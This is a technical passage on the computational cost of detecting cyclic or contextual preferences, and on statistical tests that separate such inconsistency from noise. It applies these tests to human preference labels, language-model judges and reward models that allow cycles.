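A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, as a completed sudoku is. NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and NP-hard problems are at least as hard as those. Every known method for solving NP-hard problems can take time that grows faster than any fixed power of the input's size.

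| Question | Method | Worst-case cost | Practical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the preferences contain a directed cycle? | Deleting unbeaten answers | Linear | Many millions of judgments |
| Which scores fit best, and how much do they miss? | Sparse least squares and Laplacians | A low power of the input's size | Millions of judgments |
| Which ranking reverses the fewest judgments? | Integer programming | NP-hard | A few dozen answers, or more if cycles are rare |
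| Can any fixed marks match the combinations that occur? | Constraint solver | NP-complete | Dozens to thousands of answers, depending on the design |
| Could a population of rankings have produced the choices? | Linear program | NP-hard | About 10 answers if the program lists every ranking |
| How much of the data can fixed marks explain? | Linear program with one column per global assignment | NP-hard | About 20 yes-or-no items |

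The sizes are rough guides for one ordinary computer.

### Where the difficulty comes from

The deletion procedure for directed cycles handles each answer and each arrow once, so doubling the data doubles the time. HodgeRank's fit is nearly as fast. Its solver improves the scores in steps, going through the comparisons once per step. It needs more steps when some answers are linked only by long chains of comparisons, because a correction at one end takes many steps to reach the other.

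Splitting the residual into curl and harmonic parts takes more computation, because the program then has to process every triangle. If raters compared all pairs among 1,000 answers, there would be 499,500 pairs but about 166 million triangles. The analyst can skip the split in that case, because the harmonic part must be zero.

Finding the closest ranking is much harder. It amounts to removing as few arrows as possible to leave no cycle, which is one of the 21 problems Richard Karp listed as NP-complete in 1972. The population test for rankings is also hard. It checks whether a point lies inside the linear ordering polytope. Martin Grötschel, László Lovász and Alexander Schrijver showed in 1981 that, for shapes like this one, that check is about as hard as finding the best corner for a given set of weights. The corners are rankings, so finding the best one is the same as finding the closest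 ranking.

The search for fixed marks is a constraint satisfaction problem, as *Contextuality, Cohomology and Paradox* points out. Each context has a list of the combinations of marks that raters gave, and the task is to choose one mark per answer so that every context's combination is on its list. Zhuk (2025), in *Singleton algorithms for the Constraint Satisfaction Problem*, notes that the general problem is NP-complete. For example, suppose raters give marks from 1 to 3, never give both answers in a pair the same mark, and use every other combination. Finding fixed marks then means colouring the comparison graph with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

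The same search takes linear time when accept-or-reject marks are collected in pairs, because each combination that never appears gives a rule such as "a rater who rejects a1 accepts b2". The contextual fraction is still hard to compute. Itamar Pitowsky proved in 1991 that it is NP-complete to decide whether any mixture of fixed yes-or-no marks reproduces a given set of pairwise probabilities.

### How fast the linear programs grow

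The program for the contextual fraction has one column for each way of assigning a fixed mark to every item. For rankings, it has one column per ranking.

| Data | Number of columns |
|---|---|
| 20 yes-or-no items | 1,048,576 |
| 20 items on a five-point scale | About 95 trillion |
| 10 ranked items | 3,628,800 |
| 18 ranked items | About 6.4 quadrillion |

The program in the first row is manageable. If the 20 items form a ring of pairs, its matrix has 80 rows and about 84 million entries, three-quarters of them zero. For the five-point scale, storing the marks at one byte each would take about 1,900 terabytes. The last row matches the size of the Apple Watch experiment from an earlier section, so a program that listed every ranking could not have analysed that experiment.

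In September 2026, Vallée published timings for the ConteXtuAlity package on rings of yes-or-no items. The benchmark ran the computation 100 times at each size, with new random data each time and two different solvers. The running time grew at least exponentially with the number of items for both the contextual fraction and the signalling fraction. The timings leave out the time taken to create the design, so they may understate the total time. On designs with randomly chosen contexts, the times varied more and had no clear pattern.

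A ring is one of the easiest designs to test, as the formula in the next part shows. The exponential growth therefore comes from listing every assignment, and a better method can avoid it.

Users of the package who want to allow only rankings are much better off generating them directly. Vallée shows how to add a restriction by building the full matrix and then deleting columns, but for all pairs among 10 answers, that matrix has 2⁴⁵ columns, or about 35 trillion, of which only 3,628,800 are rankings.

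### Ways to test larger datasets

For a single ring of n yes-or-no items with marginal agreement, a short formula replaces the linear program. The contextual fraction is

(S − (n − 2)) / 2,

or zero if this is negative. To find S, which the previous section defined, add up the correlations without their signs. If an even number of them were negative, subtract twice the smallest one. In the four-answer example, S is 2.8 and the fraction is 0.4, as before. Vallée uses the same relation as a check on the five-measurement physics experiment. The computed fraction of 0.447 implies a correlation sum of −3.894, and the experimenters had reported −3.893.

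The formula works only for one ring and two marks. Reducing a five-point scale to yes or no so that the formula applies may hide the conflict, as happened with the table of nine judgments.

A more general method divides the items into small overlapping groups. For example, 20 items on a five-point scale can be the corners of a polygon, with a context for each side, and lines from one corner can divide the polygon into 18 triangles. The program needs only the joint distribution of the three scores in each triangle, which has 125 unknowns, and equations that give the two items shared by neighbouring triangles the same joint distribution in both. The triangles form an acyclic design, so by Vorob'ev's theorem these distributions combine into one for all 20 items. The program has 2,250 unknowns instead of 95 trillion and gives exactly the same contextual fraction.

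The size of the largest group determines how much computation the method needs. When the groups are chosen to make the largest one as small as possible, its size minus one is called the treewidth of the design. A ring has a treewidth of 2. The method loses no accuracy, but it saves computation only when the design is sparse. If raters judged all 190 pairs of the 20 items, one group would have to contain every item.

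A developer can limit this computation when choosing which comparisons to collect. Suppose 20 answers are arranged in a line and raters compare each one only with the next three. The test can then use groups of four answers, which requires 10,625 unknowns on a five-point scale. This design also has many short loops of comparisons, which are the most useful for revealing an inconsistency.

For rankings, *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* describes another exact reduction. A ranking can be treated as removing answers from a set one at a time, best first. Different rankings often leave the same set of answers partway through, so the program can share unknowns between them. It needs one unknown for each remaining set and each answer that could be removed next, or n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ in total. For 10 answers, that is 5,120 unknowns instead of 3,628,800, and for 18 it is about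 2.4 million instead of 6.4 quadrillion. The number still more than doubles with each extra answer, reaching about 16 billion for 30.

Column generation starts with a few types of rater and adds others only if they could increase the total weight, which it checks using the charges from the dual program. Suppose the program for the four-answer table starts with raters who accept everything and raters who reject everything. Each type can have a weight of at most 7.5 percent, because only 7.5 percent of raters accepted both a2 and b2 and only 7.5 percent rejected both. The dual puts a charge of 1 on each of those two combinations. A rater who accepts everything except b2 gives neither combination and so has a total charge of 0. Because this is below 1, the method adds that type and solves the program again. It stops when every possible type has a total charge of at least 1, which happens once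 the weights total the 60 percent found earlier.

Bart Smeulders, Laurens Cherchye and Bram De Rock applied column generation to Kitamura and Stoye's random-utility test in 2021. The method's weakness is its search for the missing type whose choices have the lowest total dual value in the linear program. For rankings, this search is the closest-ranking problem, so the running time has no useful guarantee. Stopping early still gives a range, provided the program has found that type. Suppose the weights total 58 percent and the type's dual values total 0.95. Dividing every dual value by 0.95 makes them valid and shows that no population can explain more than about 61 percent, so the contextual fraction is between 0.39 and 0.42.

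The analyst can also test only parts of the design. A population that fits the whole dataset also fits every part of it, so if no population fits one part, none fits the whole. Twenty answers contain 1,140 sets of three, and checking the triangle inequality on all of them takes almost no time. For pairwise choices, testing sets of four or five would add nothing, because the triangle inequalities are a complete test for up to five answers. The next useful step is to test the 38,760 sets of six, each with 720 rankings.

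A full set of contexts can fail the test even if every smaller subset passes. In the four-answer example, any three of the four contexts form an acyclic design, so they would pass however the raters judged the answers.

### Solving equations instead of searching

Cohomology provides a cheaper test of whether fixed marks can match the combinations that occur. Abramsky, Mansfield and Barbosa (2011), in *The Cohomology of Non-Locality and Contextuality*, take one combination of marks in one context and ask whether it extends to a global assignment. Their method replaces the search with linear equations:

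1. In each context, list the combinations of marks that at least one rater gave.
2. Give every combination an unknown whole-number weight, which may be negative.
3. Set the chosen combination's weight to 1 and the other weights in its context to 0.
4. On each overlap, require both contexts to give the same total weight to each possible set of marks for the shared answers.

If the chosen combination extends to a global assignment, a weight of 1 on that assignment's marks in each context and 0 on everything else solves the equations. So if the equations have no solution, the combination cannot extend. Topologists express the result as an element of a cohomology group H¹. This element, called the obstruction, is zero exactly when a solution exists. Unlike the dimension of H¹ in the section on cycles, the obstruction depends on the judgments.

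The Popescu-Rohrlich box illustrates how a proof works. Marks always match in its first three contexts and always differ in the fourth, so each context has two possible combinations, which gives eight weights in total. The test chooses one combination and sets its weight to 1 and the weight of the other combination in its context to 0. But the overlap equations make all eight weights equal, which is a contradiction. Every choice of combination leads to the same contradiction, so no global assignment exists.

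Negative weights would make the population test useless, but they do less harm here because the equations exclude combinations that no rater gave and fix all the weights in one context.

Testing all 190 pairs of 20 items on a five-point scale involves at most 4,750 unknowns and about 1,800 equations. Standard methods can solve these equations in whole numbers in polynomial time. To prove a strong conflict, the analyst need only test the combinations in a single context, at most 25 here, since any global assignment must include one of them. Abramsky and colleagues also use a shortcut that records only whether each weight is odd or even. If the equations have no solution in this simpler arithmetic, they have none in whole numbers.

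The method depends only on whether a combination occurs, not how often. Every combination occurs in the four-answer table, so every obstruction is zero, although the contextual fraction is 0.4. An analyst can get around this by ignoring rare combinations. Removing the two combinations that each occur 7.5 percent of the time in every context turns the table into the Popescu-Rohrlich box, which has no global assignment. Every type of rater must therefore use at least one of the removed combinations. Summing the removed percentages over all contexts, as in the dual program, shows that a population of raters can explain at most 60 percent of the data, which is the exact limit here.

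*Contextuality, Cohomology and Paradox* proves that the obstruction detects every conflict in one large class, the All-versus-Nothing arguments. In these arguments, the marks in each context satisfy linear equations, but no single set of marks satisfies them all. For example, suppose each rater sees three of six answers. Raters always accept an odd number from {x1, y2, y3}, {y1, x2, y3} and {y1, y2, x3}, but an even number from {x1, x2, x3}, so the total number of acceptances across the four contexts is odd. But each answer appears in two contexts, so the total would be even if each answer had a fixed mark.

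The equations can also use arithmetic modulo 3, where 3 counts as one below 1. In the table of nine judgments, B then always scores one below A, and C likewise scores one below B. This puts C two below A, but the last batch puts C one below A, so the obstruction detects that conflict too.

Raters' opinions will seldom produce exact equations like these. The task is more likely to produce them, as with the faulty encoding that gives the winner of each pair 1 and the loser 0. The two marks then always add up to 1, and three such pairs in a triangle form an All-versus-Nothing argument. Abramsky and colleagues use this triangle as an example, and the obstruction is nonzero for every combination.

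### Conflicts that the obstruction misses

In general, a zero obstruction does not prove that the judgments are consistent. In Hardy's example, from the section on populations, some raters reject both a1 and b1. No fixed marks can include that combination, but Abramsky and colleagues show that the equations still have a solution.

| Context | Weights |
|---|---|
| a1 and b1 | 1 for rejecting both |
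| a2 and b1 | 1 for accepting only a2 |
| a2 and b2 | 1 for accepting only a2 |
| a1 and b2 | 1 for accepting only a1, 1 for accepting only b2, −1 for accepting both |

In the last row, the weights for accepting a1 cancel, which leaves a total of 1 for rejecting it, and the same happens with b2. The three combinations together act like a rejection of both answers, which no rater gave.

Hardy's conflict is not a strong one, since other combinations in the data do extend. Abramsky and colleagues found one strong conflict that the obstruction misses, but its design was irregular. They conjectured that the obstruction would detect all strong conflicts in designs that are symmetric and well connected. Carù (2017), in *On the Cohomology of Contextuality*, disproved this with the usual four contexts and four possible scores. In terms of ratings from 1 to 4, the counterexample has these rules:

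- a1 and b1 get the same score.
- a1 gets the same score as b2 or one more.
- a2 gets the same score as b1 or one more.
- b2 gets one more than a2, except that b2 gets 1 when a2 gets 4.

The first three rules mean that b2 can't score higher than a2, so only the exception in the fourth could apply. But if a2 gets 4, then b1 gets at least 3, and if b2 gets 1, then a1 gets at most 2. Since a1 and b1 must get the same score, no fixed scores work. The equations don't detect this contradiction. For example, starting with a score of 1 for both a1 and b1, a solution can give a2 a 1 and b2 a 2. This requires a1 to get 1 when b2 gets 2, which never occurs. But if we write each combination with a1's score first, (1, 2) can be replaced by adding (2, 2) and (1, 1) and subtracting (2, 1). Carù shows that a similar cancellation works from every starting combination, so the obstruction is always zero, and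 also proves that extending the construction to higher cohomology groups doesn't help when the data have marginal agreement.

In *Towards a complete cohomological invariant for non-locality and contextuality*, Carù (2018) refines the test to prevent such cancellations. The refined test treats each context as a single item whose possible "marks" are whole combinations. Each new context is a pair of overlapping old contexts, and each new combination is a pair of old combinations that agree on the overlap.

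One of Carù's examples is the Popescu-Rohrlich box with an extra combination, in which some raters reject a1 and accept b2. Accepting both a1 and b1 still doesn't extend, because it requires accepting a2 and rejecting b2, and no rater accepts a1 and rejects b2. The ordinary obstruction is zero because weights cancel again in the context of a1 and b2. In the refined version, accepting a1 and b1 can be paired only with accepting a1 and b2. This fixes every weight in that context, so they can't cancel. Accepting b2 then requires rejecting a2, which requires rejecting b1, and this contradicts the initial acceptance of b1.

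Hardy's example survives this first refinement because a longer cancellation still works. Carù's method lets the analyst repeat the refinement, and Carù describes the result as a complete test for "the vast majority of empirical models". But each repetition enlarges the problem. For all pairs of 20 items on a five-point scale, the first refinement raises the number of unknowns from 4,750 to as many as 427,500. No fixed number of repetitions can be enough for every design unless P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP can be solved quickly.

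### Combining equations with local checks

The k-consistency procedure, an older method, easily detects Hardy's conflict. It lists the possible marks for every set of up to k answers, then deletes any marks that it can't extend to another answer. It repeats the deletions until nothing changes, and reports a conflict if some set has no marks left.

With k = 3, the procedure first checks whether a1 can be rejected while a2 is accepted. No mark for b2 is compatible with both, so it deletes that pair of marks. It then checks whether a1 and b1 can both be rejected. If b1 is rejected, a2 can't be rejected, and the first deletion rules out accepting a2 when a1 is rejected. No mark for a2 remains, so the procedure deletes this combination, which the cohomology test missed.

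*Graph Homomorphisms and Universal Algebra* (2026) gives a running time for k = 3 that grows with the cube of the input's size when a fixed rule determines the permitted combinations. For any ring of pairs, k = 3 gives an exact answer, so it would also detect Carù's four-score conflict. There is therefore little reason to use cohomology in small or sparse designs. The equations become useful in dense designs with odd-and-even rules, where a contradiction may not appear in any small set of answers.

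*Cohomology in Constraint Satisfaction and Structure Isomorphism* (Ó Conghaile, 2022) combines the two methods. The algorithm runs k-consistency, checks whether the whole-number equations for each remaining combination have a solution, deletes the combinations that have none, and starts again. It correctly decides systems of linear equations over all finite rings, including the odd-and-even equations that k-consistency alone cannot decide. As with the obstruction, any conflict it reports is real, but it may miss some conflicts.

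Researchers have since studied how often such passes are wrong, usually for a fixed list of permitted rules. In 2017, Andrei Bulatov and Dmitriy Zhuk independently proved that, for every such list, the problem is either solvable in polynomial time or NP-complete. Their proofs give a separate fast algorithm for each list of the first kind, and researchers are looking for one simple algorithm that handles them all.

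*Limitations of Affine Integer Relaxations for Solving Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Lichter and Pago, 2024) ruled out several candidates. Lichter and Pago combined two unsolvable systems of equations, one modulo 2 and one modulo 3, and asked for a solution to either. Methods that solve whole-number equations without first fixing a combination can mix the two systems and find a false solution. Ó Conghaile's algorithm gets the right answer for k of 4 or more, because fixing a combination separates the systems. But Lichter and Pago found an NP-complete list of rules on which it fails for every fixed k, and their proof doesn't depend on whether P = NP.

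Zhuk studies a simpler method that fixes one item's mark at a time and then solves a linear program together with whole-number equations. The method is exact for every easy list of rules in which each item has at most seven possible marks, but it fails for one list with eight. A seven-point rating scale is within this limit, but the result applies only if the patterns in the ratings come from an easy list, and nothing about raters guarantees that.

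The strongest negative result so far concerns the colouring problem. Conneryd, Ghananne and Pang (2025), in *Lower Bounds for CSP Hierarchies Through Ideal Reduction*, study random graphs in which every point has the same number of neighbours. In rating terms, raters use scores from 1 to 3 and never give two compared answers the same score. For any constant number of scores, however large, some random designs would need more than that to give every answer a fixed score. Ó Conghaile's algorithm still reports no conflict unless k grows in proportion to the number of answers, which makes its running time exponential. Conneryd and colleagues point out that semidefinite programming, an extension of linear programming, detects that these graphs need many colours.

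## Telling inconsistency from noise in real preference data

Most of the examples so far used exact percentages. Real percentages come from a limited number of judgments, and random variation in those judgments can create cycles by chance. If a rater flips a coin for each pair among three answers, the choices form a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible results are cycles. An analyst who finds a cycle, a residual or a positive contextual fraction has to show that noise would rarely produce one as large.

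Different causes can produce the same pattern, and separating them takes different evidence.

| Cause | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Noise | The pattern fades when the same raters repeat the same comparisons |
| Disagreement between raters | Each rater's own judgments fit a ranking, but the pooled judgments don't |
| One rater's cycle | The same person or model keeps giving the same cycle |
| Signalling | An answer's own ratings change with its position, its neighbours or the prompt |
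| Contextuality | Each answer's own ratings stay the same, but no population of raters fits the combinations |

### How large a residual noise produces

A connected comparison graph with n items and m compared pairs has m − n + 1 independent loops, and noise can make the recorded margins inconsistent around all of them. Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs among 100 items. The true margins fit a single set of scores exactly, but each recorded margin also contains a random error with a variance of 1, so the expected sum of squared errors is 1,000. HodgeRank fits 100 scores, but adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the fitted margins, so it has 99 free parameters. Fitting each parameter removes one unit of squared error on average, which leaves 901 units in the residual, one for each independent loop.

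Perfectly consistent preferences would therefore produce a residual of about 901 here. If the errors follow a bell curve, the residual would exceed 972 only 5 percent of the time, so even 950 would be unremarkable.

Jiang and colleagues call the residual a "certificate of reliability" for a ranking. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, add a statistical test that compares the residual with its distribution under pure noise. The test requires knowing the error variance of single judgments. If that variance were 4 instead of 1, the expected residual would be 3,604, and with only one judgment per pair, the data can't distinguish that noise from real cycles. Repeated judgments of the same pair solve this problem because the analyst can estimate the error variance directly from their spread. Singh and Davidov also describe a method that doesn't need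 repeats, but the analyst must name a small group of suspect items in advance and estimate the noise from the rest.

The total residual can also miss a real cycle. Suppose that three of the 100 items form a cycle with a true margin of 2 on each side. This adds only 12 to the expected residual, while noise alone gives the residual a standard deviation of about 42. The cycle is easier to detect by looking at that triangle by itself, because its curl is 6 on average, which is 3.5 standard errors from zero.

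Counting cyclic triangles is a weaker test than measuring the residual, because the count doesn't account for the size of the margins. Singh and Davidov simulated 30 items with ten judgments per pair and real cycles in two triangles. The residual test detected the cycles in 82 percent of simulations, and the traditional count detected them in 8 percent. In another simulation, most pairs had two or three judgments, but the cycle ran through pairs with 20. Leaving pairs with fewer than ten judgments out of the residual raised the detection rate from 11 to 68 percent.

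### Simulating and resampling

When the data record which option won each comparison, the simplest check is to simulate judgments from a single reward plus noise. The analyst fits a Bradley-Terry model to the real data and uses it to generate a thousand new datasets with as many judgments on each pair as the original. The analyst then counts how many look at least as inconsistent as the real data. If fewer than 5 percent do, noise around a single reward is an unlikely explanation.

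Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.6. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that A beats C with probability 0.69. With one judgment per pair, 22 percent of simulated datasets contain a cycle. With 25 judgments per pair, the majority preferences form a cycle in about 4 percent of datasets.

The direction of the cycles also helps distinguish inconsistency from noise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a cycle from A to B to C and back to A is exactly as likely as the reverse cycle, whatever the rewards are. In this example, each has a probability of about 0.11. In the 2/3 triangle from the first section, one direction is eight times as likely as the other. If many raters have each judged all three pairs, a large imbalance between the two directions is evidence against a single reward.

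These simulations assume that judgments are independent, but one rater's judgments often reflect the same habits. Luo and Liu simulated 54 pairs with nine judgments each, in which no item was better than any other. When the judgments of a pair had a correlation of 0.1, the false-positive rate of a standard Bradley-Terry test rose from 5 to 59 percent. Their test is for differences in quality, but correlated judgments affect tests for cycles too. A correlation of 0.1 among nine judgments makes the variance of their average 1.8 times as large. In the example with 100 items, that would raise the expected residual from 901 to about 1,622, and a test that assumed independence would nearly always report an inconsistency.

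The usual remedy is to bootstrap over raters. The analyst draws raters at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all of each rater's judgments together. Recomputing the result on many such samples shows how much it depends on which raters took part. If prompts also differ in unusual ways, the analyst can resample them too.

Bootstrapping the squared residual is misleading because each new sample contains the original noise plus more noise from the resampling. If the original residual was 901 and all of it was noise, the resampled residuals would average about 1,800, which would wrongly seem to rule out a true residual of zero. A safer test is to bootstrap a signed quantity, such as the curl of a triangle chosen in advance, and check whether its confidence interval includes zero.

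### Repeating the same comparison

Asking people the same question twice is the most direct way to measure noise in their answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this in a study of how chatbots should use stored information about their users. Ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same response as before 68 percent of the time. Participants were so inconsistent when they had called a response only "slightly better" that the researchers tested their models on the "much better" judgments alone.

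We can work out how many cycles this much noise would produce. Suppose each person has a fixed ranking but gives the wrong verdict 20 percent of the time. Two verdicts on the same pair then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, which matches the study. When such a person judges all three pairs among three answers, the probability of a cycle is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

People with perfectly consistent values could therefore produce a cycle in about one in six sets of three answers. With only 75 comparisons, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 79 percent, which would put the rate of cycles between 11 and 21 percent. The estimate also assumes that every comparison is equally hard. Still, a dataset with cycles in 15 percent of such sets would not be evidence of cyclic values unless its raters were much more reliable than these.

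### Searching through many cycles

An analyst who searches for the worst cycle will always find one. If raters compared 1,000 randomly chosen pairs among 100 items, the graph would contain about 1,330 complete triangles, and noise alone would make about 67 of them look significant at the 5 percent level. The triangle with a curl of 6 would be convincing if the analyst had picked it beforehand, but noise produces an average of 0.7 triangles that extreme among 1,330.

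Holm's correction deals with this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/1,330, the next below 0.05/1,329, and so on until one fails. A triangle here would need a curl of about 7.1 to pass the first step. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) instead adds cycles to the model step by step and tests whether the remaining data still fit badly. With enough data, the analyst can also search for cycles in half of the raters' data and test only those cycles in the other half.

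### Testing for a population of raters

The simulation from a Bradley-Terry model can only rule out a single reward with random error. Testing whether any population of rankings fits the data requires a different method, because there is no single best-fitting population to simulate from.

In the 2/3 triangle from the first section, the three shares add up to exactly 2, the most a population can produce, so sampling error pushes their sum above 2 in about half of random samples. The 3/4 triangle exceeds this limit by 0.25, which is only 1.5 standard errors with 20 judgments per pair but 3.3 with 100.

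Kitamura and Stoye designed their random-utility test for many such limits at once:

1. Find the mixture of consistent raters whose choices are closest to the observed shares. The test statistic is the squared distance multiplied by the sample size.
2. Resample the data many times and record how far the shares move each time.
3. Add each of these movements to the shares predicted by a fitted mixture, and calculate the distance again.
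4. Reject the population if the original distance exceeds 95 percent of the new ones.

Step 3 starts from a fitted mixture because the simulated data must come from some population of raters. The closest mixture usually lies on the edge of what populations can produce, where the effect of noise depends on how many limits are nearby. The test therefore gives every type of rater a small minimum weight, both when it fits the mixture for step 3 and when it calculates the new distances, so that limits that are almost reached are treated as reached. With 1,000 judgments in the smallest context, Kitamura and Stoye's suggested setting reserves about 8 percent of the total weight for these minimums, and the percentage shrinks as the data grow.

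The method can also weight questions unequally, as *A Better Test of Choice Overload* (2022) does.

### Human preference labels

No one seems to have published a count of how often cycles occur in the human labels that developers use to train language models. Most of those labels come from datasets with one comparison per prompt, so these datasets contain no cycles.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that if at least three labelers each rank n responses at random, the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. For example, if three labelers rank three responses and every ranking is equally likely, the majorities form a cycle with probability 1/18. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate sets of three, so the probability of a cycle somewhere is at least 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or 44 percent.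 With 300 responses, it is at least 99.7 percent.

The theorem also covers some unequal distributions of rankings, but it guarantees only that at least one cycle exists, not that cycles are common. Developers rarely collect rankings of hundreds of responses to one prompt. The cycles in the theorem come entirely from disagreement between raters, since each rater has a consistent ranking.

Some datasets described as cyclic are artificial. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), which introduces a reward model that can represent cycles, built its test data from UltraFeedback's ratings on several criteria. For example, the researchers might compare response A with B on honesty, B with C on helpfulness, and C with A on honesty, and keep the cases that form a cycle. The four resulting datasets, of 216 to 363 examples each, don't show that any rater's own preferences formed a cycle.

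Luo and Liu's study of Chatbot Arena applies the Hodge decomposition to human preference data, using 22,998 votes on 20 models in 20 languages. Their test does the reverse of the tests for cycles. It checks whether the scores explain more of the votes than they would if the direction of every margin were random. For the LLaMA models described earlier, the scores explained 79.8 percent of the squared flow, compared with 26.4 percent expected by chance. None of 199,999 random datasets matched the real one.

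The chance level can be high. When Luo and Liu compared two models based on Pythia, the scores explained 75.8 percent of the squared flow, which was not significantly more than the 67.8 percent expected from random directions, even though it was close to the LLaMA result. A few languages supplied most of the votes, and the fit follows those languages closely whichever model they favour. A conventional Bradley-Terry test on the same 164 votes found a clear winner, with a p-value of about 0.00002. The two results are compatible because one model won 109 votes overall but lost in some languages.

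Luo and Liu ran 24 tests with Holm's correction and found a significant common ranking in 13. Ten of the others were not significant, and the last had too few comparisons for any result to be significant. Whether a test is significant doesn't establish whether the votes contain cycles. The unexplained part of the LLaMA votes contains noise as well as the disagreements and cycles mentioned earlier. The data don't record who voted or on which prompt, so nobody can bootstrap over raters or check whether different pairs of models faced different prompts.

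A statistically significant ranking can still be fragile. In the English votes, Luo and Liu could change the top model from GPT-4 to Claude Instant by deleting 139 of 20,670 judgments, chosen for their influence.

### Language models as judges

Researchers have measured cycles in language models' verdicts much more often than in human ones. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which one language model compares other models' answers to instructions. They tested two judges on four sets of three models. Each judge compared every pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers averaged its preferences across the two orders.

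GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts violated transitivity on 4.0 percent of instructions when the three models it was judging differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5 percent when they were closely matched. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was between 20.9 and 22.9 percent in all four sets, only slightly better than the 25 percent that coin flips would give. Xu and colleagues suggest that its verdicts mostly reflected its biases because it couldn't distinguish the answers.

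One of these is position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, which counts as signalling in the terms used here. Xu and colleagues found that it contributed to the cycles but was not the only cause. The remaining cycles could come from noise or from a stable cycle in the judge's preferences, and the increase for closely matched models is what we would expect from noise. When they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, the win rates among 20 models contained no cycles. Both judges are several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

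A judge can produce more preference cycles and still be more accurate. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that judges were more accurate in pairwise rankings but less transitive when they wrote out their reasoning first.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on higher-stakes decisions: which of two homeless households should get housing first, or which of two emergency patients was more urgent. The researchers measured how often each model's choices formed cycles and how similar its overall rankings were in two separate runs. A model with more cycles could still have more stable rankings. Llama had the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but Qwen had the most stable rankings on all four, even though it had the most cycles on three of them.

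The paper also reports that the share of cyclic triangles stayed roughly constant as the number of people increased, whereas it falls towards zero in the Bradley-Terry model it uses for comparison. This is not evidence against Bradley-Terry, and the cycles could still be noise. The researchers varied the number of people by drawing random subsets from one dataset. A random triangle from a random subset is equivalent to a random triangle from the whole dataset, so its chance of being cyclic stays the same under any model. The comparison model also spaces items evenly, so each added item widens the range of scores, whereas real patients are more likely to fall within the same range of urgency.

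### Language models' own preferences

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to choose between items in four tasks. The models decided which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities was larger and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and each model compared every pair repeatedly, with four phrasings of the question and the items in both orders.

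The test uses strong stochastic transitivity. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. A single reward meets this condition if its random errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every item. Chawla and colleagues simulated how large the violations would be under such a reward, without assuming a particular formula for the choice probabilities, and the models' violations were significantly larger in nearly all cases. Violations remained significant when phrasing and order were held fixed, so signalling from those sources cannot explain them all.

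This rules out the simplest kind of single reward, but a slightly more flexible one might still fit. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the model's uncertainty is high for A but low for B and C. B might then beat C 99 percent of the time, while A beats C only 84 percent of the time. That violates the condition, even though each item has a single reward and the majority preferences don't form a cycle.

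Unequal uncertainty of this kind would not explain one of the paper's examples, in which GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But 50 items contain 19,600 sets of three, so a single example is weak evidence.

Chawla and colleagues explain the violations with a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, as if the language model contained several raters with different rankings and drew one of them for each answer. They report that the mixture predicts new choices better than a single ranking does. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.6 for human respondents.

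It is less clear that the rankings represent different values. OLMo 3 7B also needed an effective 4.9 rankings to compare city populations, where only one ranking is correct. Its city rankings may reflect different ways of guessing. The method was also less reliable in simulations with five rankings than with up to four, so the highest counts are doubtful.

A mixture can fit the data better than a single reward and still not fit all of it. The Apple Watch experiment described earlier rejected every mixture of fixed rankings for two newer models, although it used menus of different sizes, not only pairs. Neither experiment tests for contextuality with marginal agreement. The BERT study in the section on shifting ratings computed a contextual fraction, but for the nouns a model inserts into a sentence.

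### Reward models that allow cycles

If human preferences really contain cycles, a reward model that can represent cycles should predict human choices better. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* tests a model that adds a cyclic term to an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward. The researchers trained it on 80,000 preference pairs and evaluated it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where a reward model mostly has to pick the best of four answers. They also tested the General Preference Model from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, which has no separate reward. The table gives average accuracy in percent for versions built on two language models.

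| Preference model | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| General Preference Model, 2 dimensions | 55.32 | 70.08 |
| General Preference Model, 4 dimensions | 56.40 | 69.69 |
| Reward plus 2 cyclic dimensions | 57.63 | 70.95 |
| Reward plus 4 cyclic dimensions | 57.12 | 70.67 |

The combined model's best scores are 1.23 and 0.85 points above the best alternative, which is too small a gain to show that people have cyclic preferences. The researchers included a constraint to improve the model, but removing it from the larger Llama version raised the score by 0.58 points, so differences of this size may be partly luck. The paper also cites an improvement from 73.53 to 74.51 percent on questions with several equally good answers. Each question in that category is worth about 0.98 points, so the improvement amounts to a single question.

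The cyclic term may also act partly as an ordinary reward. It represents each answer as a vector of length 1, and it is purely cyclic only if these vectors average to zero. In the trained Gemma model, they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). The term therefore favors some answers over most others, as a higher reward would. The paper acknowledges that the term may capture some transitive preferences.

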